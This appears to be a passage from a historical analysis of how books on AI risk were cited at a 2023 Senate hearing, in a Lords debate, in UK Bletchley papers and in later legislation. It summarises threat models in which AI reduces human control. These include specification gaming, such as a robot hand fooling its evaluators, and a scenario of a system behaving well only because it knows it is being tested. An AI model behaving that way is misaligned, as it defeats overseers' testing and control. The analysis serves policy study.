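These are named citations, the best grade of evidence, but an author who cites his own book shows only that he still stands by it. Note 41 is more informative because there Russell, a leading computer scientist, cites *Superintelligence* to a Senate subcommittee as a standard work on losing control of AI. He gave no page numbers for any of the three books, and neither did the Future of Life Institute in its pause letter. *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem* are not in the notes.

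Russell gave no source for the stories of the email from aliens and of Rutherford, which Blumenthal would repeat. For Turing's warning, he cited a typescript of the lecture. He recommended *Human Compatible* in his references for its views on jobs, but did not cite it as the source of the email story, which appears on its third page.

A search of the official record will also miss the books, because the Senate printed the prepared statements as images and the online text has only a notice that the graphics are unavailable. The only trace of the title *Human Compatible* in that text is the name of Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

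About a dozen of the notes cite newspaper and magazine articles. Russell cited *The New York Times* for Hinton's change of mind, *The Verge* for a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Ian Hogarth's essay in the *Financial Times* for investment figures. Reporters had spent the spring quoting AI scientists, and some of what Russell told the Senate in July had already appeared in their articles.

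### A new argument for language models

*Human Compatible* is mainly about machines that pursue objectives people have given them. ChatGPT fits that description poorly. Russell told the senators that with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "we don't even know what their objectives are". In the written testimony Russell explained how such a system might acquire goals that nobody chose:

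1. Developers train the model to predict the next word in text that people wrote, so it learns to imitate their choices of words.
2. People usually choose their words for a purpose, such as winning office, selling something or persuading somebody to marry them.
3. A model that imitates those choices well may learn to pursue the purposes as well.
4. Something in a conversation can then set off one of these purposes.

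Russell's example was a long exchange in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Sydney told Roose that it loved him and that his marriage was loveless. Roose tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to love. Russell thought something in the conversation had activated a "marry me" goal.

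The exchange is also what one would expect from a system that had only learned how declarations of love tend to continue. Elsewhere in his testimony, Russell compared language models with a page from a book, which displays intelligent words without being intelligent. He placed the models somewhere between the page and a person and admitted that nobody knew where. His argument gives a good reason to study what goals these systems have, but Sydney's behaviour does not show that it had any.

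This part of the testimony draws little on the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. That testimony may still have influenced later readers of the book, because Penguin reissued it in 2023 with an afterword on developments since the first edition. A phrase in both the reissue and a speech from late 2023 could have come from either the book or Russell's public statements that year.

### What Blumenthal did with the examples

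Blumenthal started his questions by reading out Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", which he said he had found in Russell's written testimony. He then mentioned the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, which many people had also thought impossible, and concluded that "we know how to do big things".

Russell had told the story to warn against relying on experts who say a dangerous technology is far off. Blumenthal left out Szilard, so his version mostly encouraged Congress by showing what a determined country can achieve. He returned to the warning a moment later, when he said "we have to be back in the office to answer that email" and called the email a siren.

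Both examples are unusually easy to trace. Russell published them in a book and adapted them for the Senate, and Blumenthal repeated them within minutes of hearing or reading them. Without the written testimony, the Rutherford quotation would have suggested that Blumenthal had read *Human Compatible* or the *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, when he didn't need to have read either.

Blumenthal may still have read *Human Compatible*. At the end of the hearing he told the witnesses, "I've read a number of your writings", which could refer to books, articles or the three statements in front of him. The only book he said he was reading was "the most recent biography of Robert Oppenheimer". His closing remark about "who the Prometheus is on AI" suggests that he meant *American Prometheus*, the basis for Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer, which had opened four days earlier. If he had also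 read *Human Compatible*, he might have mentioned it to its author, so the omission is weak evidence that he had not.

The lack of credit was ordinary for a hearing. Russell twice assured the senators that he was not proposing a "Ministry of Truth", and Blumenthal used the phrase too. Nobody mentioned that it comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, presumably because everybody knew. But few people in the room could have known that the alien email was four years old and had come from a book.

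Blumenthal was less faithful to the witnesses when he summarised their forecasts. On superhuman AI he told them, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", and suggested "just a couple of years". None of them had gone that far:

| Witness | What he expected |
|---|---|
| Amodei | In two to three years, AI that could help many more people carry out large biological attacks; truly autonomous systems some time after that |
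| Bengio | Human-level AI within "a few years or decades" |
| Russell | No date; he thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing and that predicting them was very difficult |

Bengio politely corrected Blumenthal and repeated that it could take a couple of decades. Blumenthal seems to have applied Amodei's date for biological weapons to a different danger. His mistake made the older arguments sound more urgent than Russell, who had written one of the books, was willing to claim.

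Blumenthal also described superhuman AI without the step Bostrom and Russell cared about most, which is that a machine could do terrible things as a means of finishing a harmless task. He imagined a machine that "on its own" might create a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply, but he gave it no reason for doing so. He came closer to their books in his opening remarks, where he said that disasters could be "simply the result of mistakes, not malign intention".

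He had named his source for the Rutherford quotation, but at the 16 May hearing he read Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machine intelligence back to him without saying where it came from. Bengio cited the May hearing in July, when he reminded the senators that Altman had told them AI "could go terribly wrong". Altman had actually said "quite wrong".

### What the senators asked about

Five senators attended in July, and four spoke. Their questions, set out below from the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, reflect their priorities better than the examples do.

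| Senator | Subjects of questions |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | The 2024 election; countermeasures against superhuman AI; rival countries; "safety brakes"; reports of accidents; the quality of safety tests; open-source models |
| Josh Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic; chips and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan; workers in Kenya; what Congress should do first; payment for personal data |
| Amy Klobuchar | Fake election videos; telephone scams; control over one's name, image and voice; researchers' access to social media data |
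| Marsha Blackburn | Privacy; whether the industry could regulate itself; the incomes of musicians and other artists |

Only Blumenthal asked about machines escaping human control. His first question to the witnesses, right after the email and the siren, was about the next election. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations control AI. Blumenthal called job losses "one of potentially the worst nightmares".

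The only document a senator put into the record was a *Wall Street Journal* article from the day before. It reported that workers in Kenya had been traumatised by filtering violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, and Hawley read out their average pay, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. The article gave him figures, victims and a company to blame, which *Human Compatible* could not provide for a superintelligence.

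All four senators brought up social media and Congress's failure to regulate it, which gave Russell an opening for the book's most familiar example. In connection with a bill that she and Blumenthal supported, Klobuchar asked him why researchers needed access to the platforms' data. He answered that recommendation algorithms can shift the opinions of hundreds of millions of people in ways that are "probably not deliberate". His answer illustrated the King Midas problem. Russell had failed to interest anyone in that name, but the example was relevant to a bill that some of the senators had already written.

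Russell was more cautious about the evidence in his written statement than in his spoken one. In the spoken statement, he said that the algorithms had learned to maximise clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In the written one, he based the claim about manipulation on theory and simulations, and the claim about polarisation on "common sense". He added that nobody outside the companies could test either claim properly, because the companies kept their data secret. He told Klobuchar that his group had spent three years negotiating with one large platform, which then withdrew. The lack of data is a good argument for Klobuchar's bill, but it is also a reason to doubt Russell's unqualified statement about polarisation.

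Much of the most specific testimony did not draw on the older books. Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term, and spent his opening statement on the medium-term ones. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and that its models could already fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Ord's *The Precipice* had ranked engineered pandemics second only to AI as a risk, but Amodei relied on his company's own tests.

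### Remedies from other sources

Russell's proposals to the subcommittee came only partly from *Human Compatible*. Blumenthal credited him with the idea that a company must be able to terminate its AI system, and asked whether the law should require such "safety brakes", as Microsoft called them. In his written testimony, Russell attributed the idea to guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, drew up in 2018. He wanted companies to build in a way to stop a system and all its copies, and to use it if the system began to replicate itself.

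Russell's coffee argument in the book is that a capable machine would disable its off switch, so requiring one might not help much. He called his basic requirements "necessary but not sufficient" and thought they would force companies to learn how their systems work. A company that did not understand its own system could go out of business if regulators could take its product off the market until it proved that the fault would never recur.

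The remedy Russell did develop in the book, machines that are uncertain about what people want, takes up one line in a list of research topics. He admitted in the accompanying note that the technology was far too undeveloped for regulators to require, so senators who wanted to write a law that year could not do much with it.

Russell's influence on the hearing came partly from new analogies, independent of his book, that he used to make regulation sound normal. He wrote that food safety experts had assured him that there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. He told the senators that designers of nuclear plants once had to limit major accidents to one in 10,000 years and now had to limit them to one in 10 million years. On open-source AI, he asked them to imagine a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to keep too much of it in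 one place.

### The Lords debate of 24 July

A day earlier, Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, had opened a House of Lords (2023) debate on the development of advanced AI, its risks and its regulation. He thought there had been "much hyperbole" about the risks but that Parliament should take them seriously, including existential ones. He described a superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but Ravensdale credited nobody and the definition was in newspapers by July 2023, so it counts as a shared idea.

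The book he did name was Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, for its account of tedious work in a pin factory. He cited the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change for the argument that unlikely disasters deserve attention, an argument readers of *The Precipice* would recognise. Weitzman argued that the worst cases can matter more than the likely ones when a society decides how much to spend on prevention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 99% chance of causing £1 billion of damage and a 1% chance of causing £1,000 billion. The expected damage is about £11 billion, of which £10 billion comes from the unlikely case, so a government that planned only for the likely case would spend far too little.

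Ravensdale compared the arrival of superintelligence to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Aztecs had lived much as they always had, he said, until "the white sails of the fleet of Cortés" appeared on the horizon in 1519. There is no good reason to think that he adapted this from Russell's aliens. Both comparisons involve a more powerful civilisation arriving from elsewhere, but the aliens send a warning thirty to fifty years ahead, which Cortés did not, and anyone who knows the history could have thought of the conquest as a comparison.

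The comparison is historically shaky. The Aztec empire was about a century old in 1519, not thousands of years old as Ravensdale implied, and the conquest took more than two years. Cortés's small, better-armed force also had help from tens of thousands of local allies and from smallpox, which killed a large part of the population. The corrected history may be more useful for thinking about AI, because it suggests that a powerful newcomer is most dangerous when some of the people already there choose to help it.

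The next three speakers show how varied the peers' concerns were:

- Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract people from present risks and opportunities. She was concerned about large technology companies and about writers, musicians and publishers whose work had trained AI models without payment.
- Lord Browne called AI "a potentially existential risk" and compared it to climate change, but his questions were about public trust, weapons, and which part of government was in charge.
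- Lord Kakkar confined himself to healthcare, where he was worried about fragmented data and gaps in regulation.

None of these four named Bostrom, Russell, Ord or Christian, or any of their books, even though Browne had links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and so knew people who worked on these arguments full time. In the debate he mentioned briefings that peers had received and three years of government publications, which he had read to prepare. He and Ravensdale both cited a recent report by Tony Blair and William Hague. It proposed a national AI laboratory, and Browne wanted the minister to consider its suggestion that the government's new AI taskforce should report directly to the prime minister. For a peer with a few minutes to question a minister, a proposal like that was more useful than a philosopher's account of what a superintelligence might want.

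Lord Fairfax, who spoke later, did quote one of the older authors, Bostrom, on beneficial superintelligence, and the quotation seems hopeful. It is not clear where he found the words. Even if they matched the end of *Superintelligence* exactly, he could have found them in Russell's *Human Compatible*, which reprints part of that passage, including Bostrom's hope for a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The quotation is still useful evidence that peers did not know Bostrom only for his warnings of catastrophe, as newspaper readers might have after that spring's paperclip stories.

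### Committees at Westminster

At the end of August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on the governance of AI. The MPs set out twelve challenges for policy. The last, after bias, privacy, copyright, employment and others, was the "existential challenge", the possibility that AI might threaten human life. The committee's predecessor had thought in 2016 that it was too early to regulate AI as a sector, so listing human survival as a matter for government was a real change. The phrase is not evidence that the MPs drew on any of the books. "Existential" had been common in coverage of AI since the spring, and they could have taken it from a newspaper, a witness or the extinction statement.

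In July, Stowell told the House of Lords that her committee's inquiry into large language models would "separate hype from reality". She wanted to avoid being blinded by either the companies' rosy promises or "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation", and planned to hear from technology firms, start-ups, academics and regulators. The committee began taking evidence in September.

The committee's three-year period probably mattered more to the older arguments than its choice of witnesses. Stowell said the committee would examine how the models were likely to develop over the next three years and whether existing regulators could cope. That period was sensible for an inquiry that had to produce recommendations, and it suited questions about copyright, competition and fraud. It left little scope to consider the machines in Bostrom's and Russell's books, which both men had thought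 might be decades away.

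## What government papers and bills cited, July 2023 to 2026

Civil servants usually list their sources in background papers, while speakers in a debate seldom do, so a reader can count how often the older books appear and see which claims they support. The most useful cases are two papers that the UK government published in October 2023 to prepare for the Bletchley summit. Their writers had good reason to collect the strongest arguments about dangerous AI, but only one of the 468 notes and references in the two papers names any of the four books.

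### The discussion paper's 279 notes

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* covers what the most capable AI systems could do and what might go wrong. Some of its 279 notes only define a term, while others cite several works.

| Part of the paper | Notes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and capabilities, present and future | 1–103 | 103 |
| Conditions that make many risks worse, such as poor testing and competition | 104–151 | 48 |
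| Societal harms | 152–191 | 40 |
| Misuse | 192–247 | 56 |
| Loss of control | 248–279 | 32 |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is in note 269. *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem* are not in the notes at all.

Searching for "Superintelligence", "precipice" and "alignment problem" brings up five notes, but four of them cite other works with similar titles. Note 97 cites *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Note 148 cites "Racing to the precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman about competition between AI developers. Notes 267 and 270 cite "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", in which Richard Ngo and colleagues restate the case for worrying about misaligned AI in terms of how engineers train modern neural networks.

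Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is cited in only one of the 279 notes, but that note is among the ten, 263 to 272, that the officials used to explain why a future system might try to reduce human control. Their explanation of how this could happen without anyone intending it has four steps.

| Step | What the notes cite |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a highly advanced AI system has only the goals its developers intend. | Ngo's paper and a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI with human feedback |
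| Researchers have seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. | Krakovna's article on specification gaming and four other works |
| Many unintended goals would be easier to achieve if people had less control. | Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* |
| A system that consistently pursues such a goal might therefore reduce human control without being told to. | Ngo's paper and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI |

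The third step is instrumental convergence. The argument depends on it because the laboratory failures in the second step do not show that a more capable system would resist people. The officials cited only Bostrom for this step and named the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute had not done in the pause letter.

This is the clearest named citation of *Superintelligence* in an official paper from 2023. Whoever added it knew which chapter contained the claim but may not have read the chapter, since Ngo and Carlsmith both build on Bostrom's work and a drafter could have found the reference through either. The officials did not endorse the conclusion. They called this route to losing control "controversial" and wrote that experts disagreed significantly about how likely it was.

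### Familiar arguments with other sources

Elsewhere in the discussion paper, the UK government made several arguments similar to those in the older books but cited other works for them. The officials wrote that AI which automates AI research could speed up progress significantly and leave less time to prepare, which is a cautious version of the intelligence explosion. Note 97 cites a blog post by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Drexler's report. The claim is a step in Bostrom's argument, but Drexler disputes Bostrom's picture of very advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, arguing that it could consist of many separate services instead.

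Russell's King Midas problem appears as the "specification problem". The officials cited engineers and DeepMind researchers to explain that developers generally can't write complex goals directly into code, so they have to teach a system indirectly, and it learns only an approximation. They used real cases instead of the myth, including the robot hand that fooled its evaluators by hovering in front of the camera. In another, a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, designed an antenna that picked up signals from its surroundings.

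The officials also wrote that organisations were "already deploying misaligned AI systems that are causing harm in unexpected ways", and gave the example of recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. Russell had made the same point about social media feeds in *Human Compatible* and before the Senate, but the officials cited a 2021 study of recommender systems instead.

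The closest parallel to Christian's *The Alignment Problem* comes at the end of a passage on bias, with no source cited. The officials wrote that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This is the central idea of Christian's book, but the officials could easily have reached it from the paper's own definition of alignment, which covers human values as well as intentions. The sentence therefore shows only a shared idea, not that they drew on the book.

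Note 272 cites a 2023 news article about Russell's views and names him as a researcher who believes that loss of control is the default result of current AI development. Note 263 cites Bengio's testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee in Washington that July for the possibility that somebody might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. The paper appeared in London within three months of that hearing.

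These notes give some support to the critics who complained of a narrow circle of experts. Seven notes cite work by Davidson, Carlsmith, Karnofsky or Ajeya Cotra, all of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. Note 262 cites two forum posts on how people could gradually lose control without any single system seizing it. Paul Christiano, who wrote one of the posts, was on the panel that reviewed the paper. The circle around the older books was well represented, but mainly through its recent blog posts and reports.

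The officials also drew on people outside that circle. Their panel included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of claims about AI. They cited Bender and Hanna's article in *Scientific American* twice and *Superintelligence* once.

They also used surveys more carefully than the newspapers had that spring. They cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey only for predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and they mentioned its critics and its 17% response rate. They also cited the survey of language researchers that had produced headlines about a "nuclear-level catastrophe", but as evidence that many researchers do not expect human-level AI within twenty years and are not concerned about it.

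### The annex

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote the companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The paper's reference list has 189 entries, including at least six repeats, and none is for any of the four books.

Bostrom is in the list twice, but only as a co-author of surveys from 2011 and 2014 about when human-level AI might arrive. Russell is in it once, as one of the unnamed co-authors under "et al" in the entry for *The Off-Switch Game*. The officials cited that paper on systems that let people shut an AI down, and added that experts disagreed about whether such measures would be feasible. That disagreement is consistent with the paper, whose result depends on the machine's uncertainty and the human's competence.

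For the ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, the officials relied on three works from 2022 and 2023. One was an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Another was a post on LessWrong called "Paths to failure". The third, co-written by Shiri Dori-Hacohen, was about existing and near-term AI as a factor in existential risk. She had objected when the pause letter cited her work in support of a claim about AI that rivals people. The officials described three pathways:

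- Misalignment: a self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people and avoids correction or shutdown.
- Single point of failure: one company's AI comes to control, or underlie, several essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- Overreliance: people hand more and more control to systems they do not fully understand, until they cannot do without them.

Bostrom and Russell wrote mainly about misalignment. By October 2023 the officials could summarise their argument in two sentences using sources less than two years old, so they had little practical reason to go back to a book from 2014.

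In this part of the annex, the numbers cited in the text for about forty references are one higher than in the reference list. For example, the number given for the worry that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate risks leads to Hendrycks's overview of catastrophic risks. The intended source was almost certainly the entry before it, Bender and Hanna's article. Anyone who counts citations automatically would credit some claims to the wrong people.

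The officials cited Melanie Mitchell's critique of the AI Impacts survey twice. One citation is in a sentence on the weaknesses of expert surveys, which fits her argument. The other is in a sentence about calls for governments to treat AI as a global priority, alongside the extinction statement. Mitchell wrote the critique to challenge a frightening statistic, so this citation is another example of how citing a writer does not necessarily mean that the writer agrees.

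Reference lists also don't show what officials learned in conversation. The Government Office for Science thanked more than 50 experts, including Hinton, Demis Hassabis and two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but not Bostrom, Russell, Ord or Christian. The Cambridge researchers would still have known the older arguments well, but the annex doesn't show which expert supplied which idea.

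The part of the annex closest to the books has no references. It describes five versions of the world in 2030 that officials imagined to help policymakers plan. In one, AI agents hijack data and computing power because it helps them finish their tasks, which is Bostrom's argument about resources. In another, a company releases a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, and testers can't tell whether it is behaving well or hiding something because it knows it is being tested. Some researchers in this scenario fear that it could trigger the "uncontrolled development of a superintelligence".

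The second scenario raises the central problem of Bostrom's treacherous turn, that good behaviour during a test may prove nothing. The officials gave no source for the scenario. They may have taken the idea from a book, from one of their 50 experts or from recent research on whether language models can recognise a test, some of which they cited elsewhere in the annex. The scenario therefore shows only that a worry Bostrom described in 2014 had become ordinary enough for a government planning exercise.

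### Two meanings of existential risk

The officials defined existential risk in a short note as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse" and acknowledged that definitions vary. Ord defines it as the risk that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, but they differ on several other outcomes.

| Outcome | Existential for Ord? | Existential in the annex? |
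|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes |
| Society collapses and never recovers | Yes | Yes |
| Society collapses and recovers a few centuries later | No | Yes |
| An orderly worldwide tyranny lasts for ever | Yes | No |
| People live in comfort, but machines make every important decision for ever | Probably | No |

The annex's definition therefore covers only some of the disasters that Ord's does, along with others that his excludes. It omits permanence, which made these risks special for Ord because no later generation could repair the damage.

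The last outcome in the table matters most for AI. The officials listed overreliance as a pathway to existential catastrophe and described people becoming "irreversibly dependent" on machines. Such dependence might itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. The annex's definition also requires that the machines then fail and society collapse, so it would exclude a world in which they kept working smoothly but nobody could ever take back control.

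The difference also affects risk estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that over the next century AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction, a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse, a 5% chance of creating a lasting tyranny and a 4% chance of causing a collapse from which people recover. If only one of these can happen, the risk is 8% by Ord's definition (2 + 1 + 5) and 7% by the annex's (2 + 1 + 4). The totals are close, but only three percentage points of each cover the same outcomes. An official comparing Ord's 1 in 10 with an estimate based on the annex's definition could easily think the two agreed.

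The officials gave no probability of their own. They wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, and that many experts thought it "highly unlikely". The annex ends with a scale that British intelligence analysts use to give such phrases a consistent meaning, where "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10–20% and "remote chance" means 0–5%.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI would therefore be "highly unlikely" in official language, as would his 1 in 6 for all existential risks together, which he compared to Russian roulette. The officials probably didn't mean 10–20% when they reported experts' views, because elsewhere they described the same view as "very low likelihood". But a minister who read only the summary might take "highly unlikely" as a reason to relax, even though it means 10–20% on the government's own scale.

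### Briefings for legislators

Legislators also rely on short briefings from research staff. The House of Lords Library (2023) prepared one for the debate that Lord Ravensdale opened on 24 July. The briefing links to its sources instead of numbering them, and mentions none of the four books.

The briefing covers existential risk in a single sentence, as the last of fifteen dangers in a list from an article on the *Forbes* website by the futurist Bernard Marr. Earlier items include bias, lost jobs and the loss of human connection. The briefing does not mention the extinction statement, which was published almost eight weeks before the debate. The Library used an answer from ChatGPT, alongside definitions from human experts, to explain the main kinds of AI.

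The Library gave the pause letter much more space. It reprinted the letter's questions about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but not the sentence to which the Future of Life Institute had attached its footnote. A peer who read only the briefing would therefore not have seen that the letter recommended *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible*.

The briefing also has a long section on Tony Blair and William Hague's report, which both Ravensdale and Lord Browne cited in the debate. They could have read the report independently, but Browne mentioned the briefings that peers had received. The Library's choice of sources explains what speakers cited in the 24 July debate better than anything in the four books does. The Government Office for Science later listed the Library's briefing among "high-quality" reports on the current risks of AI.

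The Congressional Research Service does similar work for members of the US Congress. Harris (2023), *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the service dated 4 August, cites none of the books in its 63 notes and does not discuss existential risk, the pause letter or the extinction statement. One note cites the 2016 White House report that mentioned fears of superintelligent machines, but only for the history of the technology. The gravest warning in Harris's report comes from Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who testified to a Senate committee about new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons.

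The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page brief from June, has no notes and does not discuss existential risk either. Both American papers do use the specialist term "capability overhang" for abilities that an AI system has but nobody has yet discovered. Neither gives a source for it.

*General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a European Parliament research note, described the systems behind ChatGPT for members negotiating the EU's AI Act. It is dated 31 March, days after the pause letter became news. Madiega reported the call for a six-month pause, but he named the Future of Life Institute as one of several groups that wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The other experts he named proposed ways to draft the law, such as creating a separate risk category for these systems.

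| Document | Date in 2023 | Notes or references | Citations of the four books | Main source on catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper | October | 279 | 1 (*Superintelligence*) | Ngo, Carlsmith, Bostrom, Bengio and the extinction statement |
| UK annex | October | 189 | 0 | The extinction statement, Hendrycks and a LessWrong post |
| House of Lords Library briefing | July | Links only | 0 | The pause letter and the *Forbes* article |
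| Congressional Research Service report | August | 63 | 0 | Matheny's testimony, on weapons |
| Congressional Research Service brief | June | None | 0 | None |
| European Parliament research note | March | Links only | 0 | The call for a pause |

The three documents with numbered lists have 531 notes and references in total, and only one of those entries names one of the books. The annex discusses existential risk at length but doesn't mention any of the books. Six documents are too few to represent everything that officials read in 2023, but these six consistently mention the books rarely or not at all.

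The purpose of the parliamentary and congressional papers probably explains much of what they cited, since they described laws that already existed or that legislators were drafting. In the June briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, Madiega (2023) explains that the European Commission's proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI and their risks. A law organised around uses such as recruitment, credit and border control has little room for a general argument about the goals a very capable machine would pursue.

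American bills were similar. As of June 2023, Harris had identified 40 bills in the new Congress that were mainly about AI or had provisions on it. Congress had passed none of them. The subjects she listed included political advertisements, export controls, workplace surveillance, weather forecasting and wildfires. The proposal closest to the subject of catastrophe would have kept AI from making decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. She had counted 75 such bills in the previous Congress, on equally practical subjects, and six of them became law.

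### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

Politicians who wanted to discuss the gravest risks in 2023 usually quoted a campaign statement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) noted that Ursula von der Leyen "directly quoted" the Center for AI Safety on extinction in her speech that September. Earlier, in April, Members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act had responded to the pause letter with a call to action, sharing some of its concerns but distancing themselves from its more alarmist side. Short public statements like these suited politicians better than a book because a politician could quote one in full and point to its many signatories.

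The White House had also become less dismissive since 2016. Its updated plan for AI research lists an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the remaining long-term dangers, in a sentence highlighted by the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Progress on the EU AI Act*. The plan mentions that "self-modifying AI" could create this risk, which recalls the self-improving machine described by Good and Bostrom. That idea was decades old, so the sentence is not evidence that a particular book influenced the plan.

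The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 gave the idea of alignment its widest official backing. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

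Diplomatic declarations do not have footnotes, so the absence of the books from this one is not evidence about their influence. The discussion paper had defined alignment in terms of human values and intentions, but the Declaration mentions only intent. This may have made it easier for governments as different as those of the United States and China to sign, since they did not have to agree on whose values a machine should follow. The Declaration's wording also leaves out a problem that Russell and Christian both discuss, which is that people's instructions can be a poor guide to what they value.

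The signatories also explained the danger differently. They wrote that these problems of control arise partly because nobody fully understands what the systems can do, which makes them hard to predict. The Declaration does not give Bostrom's reason, that a system with the wrong goal would gain from reducing human control. The UK government had included that reason in the discussion paper a week earlier, citing his book.

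The European Union repeated the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the introductory part of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, as one of the risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. The lawmakers credited "international approaches" rather than a specific source. A lawyer could trace the idea from the Act to the Bletchley summit, but would need the papers prepared for the summit to trace it to *Superintelligence*.

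### Official language from 2024 to 2026

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held the last of their AI Insight Forums, one of which they advertised as a discussion of "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". When they published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, they gave the corresponding chapter a milder title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

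The senators noted that people disagreed about what artificial general intelligence meant, and asked Senate committees to define it, judge how likely it was and assess how serious the risks would be. Bostrom and Ord had tried to answer these questions years earlier. The senators' evidence was what participants had told them at the forums. Their best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence.

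In his annual speech on threats to Britain, on 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that his organisation had to consider the future risk of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself broadly optimistic about technology. He added that AI might never "mean" to harm people, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to do so.

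The remark about intention is close to Bostrom's and Russell's central point, that a machine can be dangerous without malice. Blumenthal mostly left this out when he described rogue machines in 2023. McCallum cited no book or study, but referred to the work of MI5, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute. His speech counts as a shared idea under the grades of evidence used here, but his job made it newsworthy. In 2025, someone arguing that loss of control was a serious concern could quote the head of MI5, who wasn't selling a book or promoting an AI company.

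In July 2023, Ravensdale had to rely on the example of Cortés and the Aztecs to persuade his colleagues in the House of Lords that superintelligence was worth their time. When members debated the risks again in January 2026, they could cite a declaration on the control of AI that governments had since signed, and an EU regulation that included the same concern.

The boldest use of the older vocabulary is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and that has not become law. According to a November 2026 *Reason* magazine article, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its name is poor evidence that the sponsors drew on Bostrom, since by 2026 they could have met the word "superintelligence"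 almost anywhere.

The proposal also goes against Russell's advice in *Human Compatible*, where he doubted that a ban could work. Nobody can test whether a system exceeds people in virtually all domains until somebody has built it, and by then a ban on superintelligence would be too late. Sanders and Casar therefore proposed banning systems with certain "precursor" traits as well. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI, which Good called an intelligence explosion.
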